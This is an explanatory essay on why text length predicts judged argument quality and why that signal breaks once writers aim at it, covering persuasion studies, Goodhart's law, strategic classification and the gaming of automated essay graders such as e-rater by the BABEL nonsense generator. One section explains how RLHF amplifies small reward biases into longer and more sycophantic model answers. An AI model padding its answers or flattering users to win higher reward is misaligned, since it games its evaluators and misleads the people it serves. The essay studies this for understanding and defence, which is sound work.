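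Among the least informed students, those who read the long version ended up about 1.5 points closer to the speaker's view than those who read the short one, but among the best informed the difference was only about 0.1. The best-informed students responded to quality instead, ending up about 1.1 points closer to the speaker's view after reading strong arguments than after reading weak ones. The least informed were slightly more persuaded by the weak arguments, but the difference was not significant.

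These results fit the shortcut explanation well, but each average came from only 8 to 14 students. When Wood and colleagues tested directly whether the effect of length depended on knowledge, the result was not significant. In samples this small, chance can easily produce an effect in one group and none in another, so that pattern doesn't show that the groups differ.

The experiment also gives little evidence that length alone raises judged quality. The students rated how strong, carefully thought out, convincing and fair the arguments were. On the combined 15-point scale, the strong arguments averaged about 10.6 and the weak ones about 5.9. The long versions averaged about 8.5 and the short ones about 7.9, which was not a significant difference. So length seems to have changed some students' opinions without making them rate the arguments much more highly. The effect might be larger in a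 preference pair, because a judge who sees two texts side by side can easily tell which is longer.

Students rated the speaker as somewhat more expert when he gave the long versions. This difference came from the better-informed students, even though length barely changed their opinions on the issue. They may have used length to judge his expertise but relied on what they already knew to judge the issue.

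A newer experiment with AI-written explanations fits the shortcut explanation better. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a language model's answers and asked how likely each was to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. People often ask language models about things they don't know, and in the experiment by Wood and colleagues, the least informed readers were the ones whose opinions changed with length.

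### Are cues different from arguments?

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, rejected the division of persuasion into two kinds. They argued that cues and arguments are both evidence, and that readers draw conclusions from both by the same kind of if-then reasoning.

In one of their examples, an environmental expert says household appliances should not use freon because it destroys the ozone layer. One reader believes anything that damages the ozone layer should be banned, so she accepts the conclusion because of the argument. Another believes experts are right, so he accepts it because of the speaker. The length rule has the same form: long arguments are strong, this argument is long, so it is strong.

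Kruglanski and Thompson acknowledged that many published results seemed to contradict them. They replied that cues and arguments do not have to differ in length or difficulty. Pierro, Mannetti and colleagues (2005), in *Informational length and order of presentation as determinants of persuasion*, reported that the cues in earlier studies had typically been shorter than the arguments and had come before them. In Chaiken's first experiment, for example, readers learned whether the speaker was likable before they saw any of his arguments. Pierro, Mannetti and colleagues found that the differences in length and order explained the effects on persuasion, and that it did not matter whether the information was a cue or an argument.

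If this objection is right, length can still affect readers, but the explanation would be that seeing how long a text is takes much less effort than checking its reasons. An uninterested reader might then still follow a short, clear argument, and a careful reader might take length into account if she thinks it is relevant. The better-informed students who thought the long-winded speaker more expert seem to have done something like this.

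### Strong arguments and sound arguments

Dual-process researchers often conclude that careful readers respond to the quality of an argument, but this conclusion depends on how they define quality. Petty and Cacioppo called an argument strong if people who thought about it had mostly favourable thoughts.

*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) discusses an objection by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe. He argued that defining strong arguments this way makes it almost a tautology that they persuade people who think about them. He compared the finding to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. If an experiment failed to show the effect, researchers could always conclude that their strong arguments had not really been strong.

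The 2002 paper therefore checked 18 of the exam arguments by a separate standard, asking critical questions about each one, such as whether something else could explain a claimed effect. The strong arguments did better by this standard too. About 90 percent of the answers for them were favourable and only 3 percent unfavourable, compared with 71 percent and 25 percent for the weak ones.

But the strong arguments also described more attractive results. One was that the exam would lead to higher starting salaries, while one of the weak arguments was that it would make students more anxious. Readers may have preferred the strong arguments because they liked the results, regardless of the reasoning. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied how desirable an effect was separately from how well the text supported its probability,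 and found that texts with more desirable effects were more persuasive.

The 2002 paper also describes an experiment that weakened the reasoning in some arguments but kept the promised results the same. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read three arguments for a new oral exam, and half of the students read flawed versions. In one flawed version, grades had risen after a university introduced the exam, but the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. In another, a teacher vouched for the improvement in teachers' own work.

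The flaws had no significant effect on the students' attitudes, even when the exam was due at their own university the next year. With only 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The students' written comments are stronger evidence, because only 2 of the 302 thoughts they recorded mentioned the flaws. Half of the students were shown no flaws, but even among the rest, hardly anyone seems to have noticed them. A reader who has a stake in the matter and ignores length can therefore still approve an unsound argument.

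### Why longer sentences might not help

A longer sentence may raise a judge's rating by showing how one claim supports another, or lower it by being harder to read.

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) found that most of the undergraduates he asked admitted to using more complicated words to seem intelligent. But in three experiments, people judged a text's writer to be less intelligent when the wording was more complicated, regardless of the quality of the original text. A font that was hard to read had the same effect, which suggests that readers partly blame the writer for the effort of reading. When the difficulty had an obvious outside cause, such as faint printing, readers overcorrected and judged the writer to be more intelligent.

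Oppenheimer's experiments mainly tested wording, and participants judged the writer's intelligence, so the results provide little direct evidence about how people rate arguments with long sentences. If long sentences also feel harder to read, that difficulty might cancel out the benefit of showing how claims connect. This could explain why average sentence length predicted the UKPConvArg preferences hardly better than chance. A direct test would be to join or split the sentences in one set of arguments without removing the connecting words, then have judges rate each version.

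## Why does a useful predictor fail once writers aim at it?

Length predicts ratings partly because someone who has thought hard about a question usually has more to say. But adding words does not make a writer think harder. A padded argument can be as long as a careful one, so a judge who relies on length will overrate it.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example from school admissions. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. If parents found out, they could fill an attic with cheap books that nobody reads, and the school would then learn little from the number.

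*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) calls a response to a rule "gaming" if it raises the score but not the quality that matters, and "improvement" if it raises both. In the paper's example, a company prefers programmers who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more to get the job become better programmers if contributing teaches them to program, but not if skilled programmers simply contribute more. Past applications could show the same correlation between contributions and skill either way. Likewise, the length baseline's 77 percent accuracy on UKPConvArg shows that longer posts usually won, but not what would happen if people wrote longer posts to win.

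Some ways of lengthening an argument improve it. A student who has to fill another page may look for another reason and find a good one. The causal argument is about padding, which adds text but no new reason or evidence.

### Picking long arguments and padding short ones

An invented example shows how differently selection and padding work. Measure length and judged quality on scales where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and suppose that

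L = 0.6q + 0.8e

Here L is an argument's length, q is its judged quality, and e is everything else that affects length, such as a chatty style. Both q and e are normally distributed, and they are independent of each other. The correlation between length and quality is then 0.6, about what Gleize and colleagues found within the debates of UKPConvArg, and the best prediction of quality from length is 0.6 × L. We assume for now that the judges recognize padding and disregard it, so it doesn't change q.

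Suppose first that no writer knows length matters, and someone picks the longest of 16 arguments. On average, the longest of 16 is 1.77 standard deviations longer than a typical argument, so its expected quality is 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06 standard deviations above average. An argument that good is better than about 86 percent of the others, so picking by length works well here.

Suppose a writer pads an argument by two standard deviations of length. Its predicted quality rises by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, but its real quality doesn't change.

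Padding weakens the correlation between length and quality because some writers pad more than others. Suppose the amounts of padding have a standard deviation of 2 and are unrelated to quality. The variance of length rises from 1 to 1 + 2² = 5, and the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.6 / √5, or about 0.27. If all the writers padded by the same amount, their arguments would stay in the same order by length and the correlation would still be 0.6.

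The example also extends to truth. Let truth be the accuracy of an argument's claims, measured on the same kind of scale, and suppose it has a correlation of 0.3 with judged quality. This figure is only an illustration. If length has no other link to truth, the correlation between length and truth is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Picking the longest of 16 honest arguments then raises expected truth by only 0.18 × 1.77, or about 0.32 standard deviations. Padding reduces this gain further:

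| Standard deviation of padding | Correlation of length with quality | Gain in quality from picking the longest of 16 | Gain in truth from picking the longest of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.06 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Real judges may give padded arguments higher ratings. Suppose each standard deviation of length added by padding raises ratings by half a standard deviation, and the amounts of padding again have a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between length and ratings then rises from 0.6 to 0.82, because padding now raises both, but the correlation between ratings and truth falls from 0.3 to 0.21. A researcher who compared length only with ratings would conclude that length had become a better predictor and would miss that the ratings had become less accurate.

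### What it costs to fake length

A feature that people can fake may still be informative, as long as producing it takes a poor arguer more effort than it takes a good one. Suppose an essay prize is worth $100 to each entrant and requires 2,000 words. A writer with a lot to say can produce them with $60 worth of effort, while a writer with little to say would need $150 worth. Only the first will enter, so the length requirement separates the two. If both can get 2,000 words from a language model for a few cents, both will enter, and the requirement no longer separates them.

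People also differ in how good they are at gaming and how willing they are to do it. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ both in what they would do without any incentive and in how easily they can do more of it. As the stakes rise or faking gets easier, an observer learns less about what people would naturally have done and more about their gaming ability, which for essays would mean their skill at padding.

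*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) assumes that people change a measured feature in proportion to their gaming ability times the weight the decision gives that feature. Doubling the weight on length would therefore double the differences in padding between writers, which means moving down a row in the table above, for example from a correlation of 0.42 to 0.27. A judge who gave length less weight would make it more informative, because writers would have less reason to pad.

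A predictor can weaken when it becomes easier to fake, as happened when Freelancer.com, an online labour market, gave some of its workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that workers with access to the tool sent letters more closely tailored to the job posts. After the tool arrived, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers fell by 52 percent. The drop was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers. Employers instead gave more weight to work histories, which are much harder to produce on demand.

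This fits the effort argument, because a tailored letter used to take time and attention. But callbacks measure employers' reactions, so the 52 percent figure does not show how much the link between tailoring and workers' ability weakened.

A language model doesn't get tired or bored when it pads its text, and the extra tokens add only slightly to the developer's computing bill. Training discourages padding only if the developer designs the reward or penalty to do so.

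### How training amplifies a small bias

The RLHF penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour usually depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the old ones. Developers set the strength of the penalty with a number β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the best possible compromise between reward and penalty:

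new probability of a text ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; the new probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Because β is usually small, dividing by it magnifies differences in reward.

Suppose the lengths of the old model's answers to a question follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The reward contains a small bonus a for each token, and the rest of the reward has nothing to do with length. An answer of n tokens then gets an extra weight of exp(an / β), so the new distribution of lengths is proportional to

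exp(−(n − μ)² / 2σ²) × exp(an / β)

Completing the square turns this into another normal distribution with the same variance and a higher mean:

new mean length = μ + aσ² / β

With a bonus of 0.001 per token, a standard deviation of 50 tokens and a β of 0.05, the mean length rises by 0.001 × 2,500 / 0.05 = 50 tokens, which is one standard deviation. A typical answer after training is therefore longer than about 84 percent of the answers produced before training.

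The bias behind this shift would be hard to notice in the preference data. If two otherwise equal answers differ by 50 tokens, their rewards differ by only 0.05. Under the usual model of preferences, judges would then pick the longer one about 51 percent of the time.

Under this formula, doubling the bonus or halving the penalty doubles the shift. The shift also depends on the variance in length, because training makes some of the old model's possible answers more likely and others less likely. If all those answers had the same length, training could not increase the mean length. With a standard deviation of 25 tokens instead of 50, the mean would rise by only 12.5 tokens.

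A trait can spread this way even if the reward has no separate bonus for it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied models that agree with a user's false beliefs. They proved that training makes a trait more common exactly when it covaries positively with exp(reward / β) among the old model's answers, meaning that the two tend to be high together. They found a similar result for best-of-N selection, in which the old model writes N answers and a program returns the one with the highest reward. So if high-scoring answers happen to be longer, training will lengthen answers for that reason too. Some of the added length may be useful, because better answers sometimes need more words.

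Lamparth and colleagues also work through examples with normal distributions, but warn that these are not meant as realistic models of RLHF. Real training may stop before the optimum, and real answer lengths need not be normally distributed. They do report that real training has repeatedly made models wordier.

With other distributions, the shift can be much larger. In the example, every extra token multiplies an answer's weight by exp(0.001 / 0.05), or about 1.02. Suppose each extra token made an answer 1 percent less likely under the old model, which gives an average length of about 100 tokens. After training, each extra token would make it about 1 percent more likely. The optimal model would then write answers close to the maximum length the developer allowed.

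### Goodhart's law

People often call this kind of failure Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more popular version is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, which *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) traces to Strathern in 1997. The 2018 paper illustrates the law with a bounty on rat tails in French-colonial Hanoi. The authorities assumed that each tail came from a dead rat, but rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

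*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing for a proxy can break its link to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect text length as a signal of argument quality.

Regressional Goodhart happens because anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. In the example with 16 arguments, the longest one has a value of e about 1.41 standard deviations above average, so the judge selects for wordiness as well as skill at arguing. Manheim and Garrabrant say this can't be avoided with any inexact measure. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems to be the easiest kind of Goodhart to deal with, because the judge can use Bayesian reasoning to work out how much to discount. A judge who expects the longest argument to be 1.06 standard deviations better than average, rather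 than 1.77, will be right on average.

In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a range where the measure no longer tracks quality as it did before. Among posts of 50 to 300 words, longer ones might be better because they contain more reasons. In a 5,000-word post, most writers would have run out of reasons long before the end. A reward model trained on short answers could therefore overrate very long ones.

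Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the proxy or on something connected to it, most simply by padding. An editor could also cause it by requiring five reasons in every article. The articles might get longer without getting better, and the number of reasons would no longer reflect how much thought each writer had given the subject.

The Hanoi rat catchers are an example of adversarial Goodhart, in which people exploit a measure because their goals differ from those of the people using it. A writer who wants a prize more than an accurate essay can exploit a judge's rule in the same way. Adversarial Goodhart often works through the other kinds, since a writer can pad an essay or push it to an extreme length where the rule fails.

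El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether further pressure on a measure becomes useless or harmful depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values. If one of the 16 writers pads an argument by ten standard deviations, that argument will almost certainly be the longest, whatever its quality. If the writer is average, the expected gain from picking the longest argument falls from 1.06 to about zero. If poor arguers are more likely to pad this heavily, picking the longest is worse than picking at random.

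### Judges who expect padding

A judge who knows that writers will pad can take it into account. Hardt and his colleagues treat this as a game in which the judge first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then decides whether to change their features to get accepted. Being accepted instead of rejected is worth 2 units, so a person makes a change only if the effort it takes, measured in the same units, is less than 2.

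Suppose the judge wants to accept texts that had more than 100 words before any padding, and each added word takes the writer 0.02 units of effort. Writers will then add up to 99 words. If the judge sets the minimum at 200 words, a writer with 101 words will add the 99 needed, which takes 1.98 units, but a writer with 100 words will not add 100, which would take 2. The rule sorts the texts perfectly by their original length, but it also makes many good writers pad.

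This solution depends on how much effort padding takes. If padding took a thousandth of the effort, the minimum would have to be 100,100 words, and if it took none, no minimum would work. The solution also fails if some writers can pad more easily than others, because the judge can't tell a padded short text from one that was longer to begin with.

A classifier can lose much of its accuracy if its designers ignore how people will respond to it. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reports an experiment in which a classifier was right 81 percent of the time on unmanipulated data. Once people could change their features, its accuracy dropped to about 54 percent, where guessing would get 50. A method that anticipated the changes came close to the accuracy possible without manipulation. But both experiments and theory in this area usually assume that changing features takes effort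 or money, and language models weaken that assumption for length by making it easy to produce longer text.

Keeping the rule secret offers only limited protection. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. In RLHF, the reward model scores every answer during training, so training can favour longer answers even if no one knows that they score higher.

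### When a gameable feature can still reward improvement

A rule can encourage real improvement even if it can be gamed, as long as honest effort is the best way to score well on the combination of features it rewards. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when this is possible, using the example of a student whose grade depends on a test and homework.

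Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both scores, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework score alone. Cheating or copying raises a single score faster than studying does. But to match one hour of studying on both scores, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes. The teacher can therefore choose weights for the two scores that make studying the best use of the student's time.

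If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, a student could use them to match an hour of studying in 48 minutes. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in this case, no grading rule under which higher scores never lower the grade can get the student to study. They also prove that if any such rule can encourage the desired effort, a weighted sum of the scores can too.

Length alone makes a poor target because padding can add words faster than research does. Suppose an hour of research adds 100 words of new evidence to an argument, while an hour of padding adds 1,000 words. Six minutes of padding then adds as much length as an hour of research, so a rule that rewards only length gives the writer no reason to do the research.

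A second feature could help. Suppose the judge also counts sources that pass a check, and an hour of research produces two of them. If a writer can get three fake sources an hour past the check, they can match the hour of research in 46 minutes, spending six on padding and 40 on faking sources. If a stricter check lets through only one fake source an hour, matching it takes 126 minutes, and a suitable rule can make research worthwhile. If padding takes no time, the rule works only if faking a source takes at least as long as finding a real one.

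A rule can sometimes encourage improvement even when it rewards only a feature that has no effect on quality. Miller and colleagues give an example in which people can change a cause of quality, a symptom of quality, or both, and the rule rewards only the symptom. The average improvement is −C₁₂, where C₁₂ describes how changing one affects the effort needed to change the other. When C₁₂ is negative, changing both together takes less effort than changing each separately, and quality improves on average.

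For arguments, research could be the cause and length the symptom. Someone who has researched a topic usually finds it easier to write another page about it, which would make C₁₂ negative. If C₁₂ were −0.5, quality would rise by 0.5 on the example's scale, even though the rule rewarded only length. If a language model could write the extra page just as easily without research, C₁₂ would be zero and quality would not improve. If C₁₂ were positive, for example because time spent padding left less time for research, the rule would make arguments worse.

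Whether the rule has a pass mark also affects how much writers pad. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that people always try to raise their scores. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead assumes that people put in enough effort to pass with reasonably high probability, and that they may not fully understand the rule. With a pass mark for length, a writer has little reason to keep padding once the text is long enough. A reward model that gives a bonus for every token rewards padding at any length.

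To choose a good rule, a judge needs to know which features affect quality, and a correlation can't show that. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as finding out what causes what. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) proposes learning about the causes from how people respond to a rule. For example, an essay contest could announce that it will favour longer entries, then have experts check the evidence in them. If the entries got longer but the evidence got no better, the organisers would know to stop rewarding length.

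## What happened when essays were graded by such features?

Since the 1960s, programs that grade essays mainly by counting features of the text have agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. One such program has given top marks to nearly 1,000 words of nonsense. The features it counts correlate with good writing in ordinary essays, but it doesn't check whether an essay makes sense.

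### Project Essay Grade

Ellis Page, of the University of Connecticut, began Project Essay Grade in December 1964. For the project, he coined "trin" to mean an intrinsic quality that graders care about, such as apt word choice, and "prox" to mean a proxy for a trin that a computer can measure, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

In the first trial, which Page (1967), in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, describes, at least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punch cards, and a program measured 30 proxes in each one. A regression then found the weights that best reproduced the teachers' ratings:

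predicted rating = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₃₀z₃₀

Each z is the number of standard deviations by which an essay is above or below average on one prox, and each w is that prox's weight. These are some of the results:

| Prox | Correlation with teachers' ratings | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in word length | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Number of commas | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Essay length in words | 0.32 | 0.32 |
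| Average sentence length | 0.04 | −0.13 |
| Number of spelling errors | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| Words on a list of common words | −0.48 | −0.07 |

Three of these proxes reflect vocabulary, and because they overlap, each gets a smaller weight than its correlation would suggest. Essay length has the largest weight of the 30 proxes. A student who lengthened an essay by one standard deviation and changed nothing else would raise its predicted rating by 0.32 standard deviations.

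Average sentence length had almost no correlation with the ratings, much as in UKPConvArg. Its weight in the formula is slightly negative, the same as the weight for spelling errors. This weight is hard to interpret because the formula also includes related proxes, such as the number of full stops.

The predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the ratings, so they accounted for about half of the variation. In a stricter test, Page fitted the weights to 138 essays and used them to grade 138 essays by other students. He then printed the correlations between five judges (four teachers and the computer) and invited readers to guess which was the computer. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and the computer's did not stand out.

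Critics expected the computer to fail at judging originality, so Page had 32 English teachers rate another set of 256 essays on five traits. After he corrected for the teachers' disagreements, the computer's predictions correlated at 0.78 with ratings of creativity and only 0.69 with ratings of mechanics. None of the proxes measures an original idea, but students with better ideas may also have written more and known more words, or teachers who liked an essay may have rated it higher on every trait.

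Page openly described his method as simulating human judgment "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced". His programs, he noted, largely ignored the order of what students wrote, so shuffling an essay's sentences would have changed its grade very little.

Education Week (1995) reported a later trial of Page's software on 1,314 essays from a test used to license teachers in 33 states. The researchers tuned the program on 1,014 of them.

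### Essay length and time limits

Human graders seem to favour length most in short timed tests. In 2005 the SAT, a US college admission test, introduced a 25-minute essay, graded by people. Critics complained that an essay's length was the best predictor of its score. Kobrin, Deng and Shaw (2007) investigated this for the College Board, which runs the SAT, in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* They counted the words and paragraphs in 2,820 essays from the essay test's first three sittings.

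Les Perelman, who used to direct MIT's undergraduate writing programme, combined data from this and other College Board studies with results from his own tests at MIT. Perelman (2012), in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, gives the share of the variation in scores that length accounts for. The last row of this table comes from a separate study of first-year psychology essays, and the correlations are the square roots of the shares:

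| Time allowed | Variation in scores that length accounts for | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% | 0.63–0.77 |
| 1 hour | about 20% | 0.45 |
| 72 hours | 10% or less | 0.32 or less |
| No time limit, at most 1,250 words | 1.7% | 0.13 |

Perelman argues that students in a 25-minute test have to write about something they may never have thought about, so their scores mostly depend on how much they can write. With more time or a familiar subject, other differences between essays matter more.

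This is plausible, but the tests differed in students and questions as well as time, and some probably had different word limits. A word limit by itself weakens the correlation, because it makes essays more alike in length. Suppose length accounts for 49 percent of the variation in scores when students can write as much as they like. If a word limit cuts the spread of lengths to a third, and each extra word still raises the expected score by the same amount, that share falls to about 10 percent. The low figures for longer assignments therefore don't prove that their graders cared less about length.

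A fluent student will often write both more and better in 25 minutes, so the high figures also don't prove that graders reward length for its own sake. To test that, researchers would have to pad some of the essays and have new graders mark both versions.

At least one case suggests that SAT graders could overlook false claims. NEPC's *No, Software Still Can't Grade Student Essays* describes how Perelman gamed the essay in 2007 with invented history, including a president named "Franklin Delenor Roosevelt" who faced a "communist threat of success". The College Board has since dropped the SAT essay, but according to The Hechinger Report's *College Board research at odds with axing SAT essay*, its stated reason was to reduce the demands on students.

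### What e-rater counts

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. Its grading program, e-rater, works much like Page's. It measures features of an essay and combines them in a linear regression fitted to human scores. ETS has published more about its features than its competitors have about theirs, so most of the debate has been about e-rater.

The program measures length indirectly. Its "organization" feature counts the essay's discourse elements, which are roughly its paragraphs, and its "development" feature is their average length in words. Multiplying the two gives the essay's length, so five elements averaging 80 words make 400 words. The match isn't exact, because main points beyond the third don't add to the organization score. But ETS researchers who examined the two features found that a word count could replace both.

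E-rater counts vocabulary as a separate part of the score. An essay does better if its words are longer and if they are rare in ordinary English. E-rater treats sentence length mainly as a possible fault, checking for too many long sentences as well as too many short ones.

None of these features measures an argument directly. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) cite a finding that an essay's content accounts for only 1 to 6 percent of the variation in scores from Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater.

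### BABEL

Defenders of automated grading used to tell Perelman that expert writers could fool the programs but students could not. He decided to see whether something less intelligent than any student could fool them. In 2014, he and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, which turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense. One of its sentences reads, "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

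The work took the team four weeks, with one meeting a week. Perelman reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that the essays got high scores from all four graders the team could access: e-rater, LightSide, a classroom version of Vantage's IntelliMetric, and EASE, which MIT developed for the online course provider edX. Pearson had refused him access to a fifth, the Intelligent Essay Assessor, because he wanted "to show why it doesn't work".

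The most detailed results come from an ETS practice site for the GRE, where e-rater graded essays on its own from 1 to 6. BABEL normally writes about 500 words. To get longer essays, Perelman generated two from the same keywords and randomly interleaved their paragraphs. Perelman, in *BABEL Generator*, lists the length and score of each of the 38 essays that received a score. Grouped by length, they look like this:

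| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600–949 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 950–999 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

A top-scoring essay received automatic feedback from the site that it "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue". One essay got no score because it was over the word limit, at 1,071 words.

These essays make it possible to separate the effect of length from that of vocabulary. The same generator produced all of them, so the long ones were no more sensible than the short ones and probably had a similar share of rare words. Even the shortest scored 4, so features other than great length must have accounted for that score. Doubling the length added one or two points. Some of that gain may have come from the extra paragraphs, which e-rater also counts.

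Vocabulary probably explains much of the 4. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) compared BABEL essays with real exam essays that e-rater had scored about as highly. It used a statistic that is 0 if two groups have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions don't overlap. The statistic was 1.00 for word rarity on all five exam tasks, and at least 0.97 for average word length. BABEL's essays therefore scored about as highly as the students' essays while using a very different vocabulary.

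Substituting a few rare words affects scores much less. In an earlier ETS experiment, researchers replaced up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and the scores of 80 to 90 percent of the essays did not change. Perelman objected that 5 percent is only ten words in a 200-word essay. No one seems to have tried replacing half the words in a real essay, which would show more clearly how much vocabulary affects the score.

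There is little evidence that BABEL relied on long sentences, though people often list them among its tricks. On e-rater's measure of sentence variety, BABEL essays overlapped a great deal with real ones, with values between 0.17 and 0.43. An excerpt that Perelman prints from a top-scoring BABEL essay has 142 words in nine sentences, or about 16 words per sentence. *Calling Out Bluff* (Singla, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) tested graders with argumentative school essays that average 18 words per sentence on one question and 21.5 on another. Perelman's is only one excerpt, but BABEL evidently didn't need unusually long sentences to get a 6.

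### The dispute over ETS's filter

Cahill and her colleagues at ETS responded by building a filter. They generated at least 1,000 BABEL essays for each of 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 without any warning. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell these essays from real ones, using only the features that e-rater already computed. It correctly classified all 41,260 essays in a test set that was not used in training.

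To check whether the filter would flag honest students, they also ran it on 434,656 real exam essays. It flagged 90, and human graders had given all but one of these the lowest score or judged them unscorable. ETS could therefore send flagged essays to a person with almost no risk to good writers.

In his 2020 reply, Perelman called the filter a solution to a problem that doesn't exist, because no student can run BABEL in an exam room. He had argued that students could learn to do what BABEL does by memorizing rare words and inflating their essays, and he predicted that the filter would not catch those who did. The filter flags essays but doesn't change how e-rater scores them. In a test of English as a foreign language, a newer version of e-rater still gave a 5 to nearly all the BABEL essays on one task, which was to compare two sources.

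Cahill and colleagues had already conceded that their filter deals with only one gaming strategy and that essays mixing nonsense with sensible text would be harder to identify. They also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. BABEL's words have little to do with one another, so its essays scored lower than real ones. The two groups' scores hardly overlapped on four of the five tasks, but they overlapped considerably on the task with two sources. Rare words that fit the topic would presumably pass this test, as would padding that stays on topic.

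Neither side tested essays by students who had been taught to write for e-rater, but there is some indirect evidence. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China on average more than half a point higher than human graders did. They suggested that coaching schools might be responsible, because their students memorize long passages that are grammatical and well structured but somewhat off topic. Human graders may notice that the passages are off topic, while e-rater would score them highly. Perelman's explanation, which could be true as well, is that e-rater misses many of the errors with "a" and "the" that native speakers of Mandarin tend to make.

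### What agreement with human graders shows

The main defence of automated grading is that its scores agree with human scores on essays that students write in good faith. Researchers usually measure this with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that a person scored i and the program scored j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. The weight wᵢⱼ is proportional to (i − j)², so a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

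A program can agree closely with human graders without assessing the argument at all. In 2006, Attali and Burstein of ETS wrote that scores based on essay length alone can agree with human scores almost as well as human graders agree with each other. They added, "Clearly, such a system is not valid." High agreement is still useful, because it shows that the program can stand in for a second grader on essays like those in the test and can help catch careless human scores.

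Rare failures also barely change measures of agreement. Suppose kappa is 0.75 on 999 ordinary essays, and human and program scores both average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Adding one nonsense essay that a person scores 1 and the program scores 6 lowers kappa only to 0.74. If coaching schools then teach many students to write such essays, the earlier kappa will no longer describe how well the program agrees with human graders.

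On the real GRE, ETS guarded against this by having both a person and e-rater grade each essay. If the two scores disagreed, a second person graded the essay and e-rater's score no longer counted. A BABEL essay would almost certainly have failed. But if the first person also overrates a padded essay, the two scores will agree and a second person won't grade it.

Even if a grading program agreed perfectly with human graders, that would not show that it rewards sound arguments, because both may be biased towards longer essays. The same is true of LLM judges.

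### Tests of neural graders

Neural networks later replaced many of the hand-picked features and agreed better with human scores. Singla and his colleagues tested whether the networks also understood essays better. They changed up to 25 percent of the text in US high-school essays, then had the essays graded by four neural graders and by EASE, which still used hand-picked features. They added irrelevant facts, song lyrics or repeated sentences to some essays, and removed or shuffled sentences in others.

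People who saw the altered essays lowered their scores by 3 to 4 points on a 10-point scale. The grading programs lowered their scores by an average of at most 2 points, and on some tests raised them by up to a point. SkipFlow's scores were among those that changed least, although its designers built it to recognize coherence.

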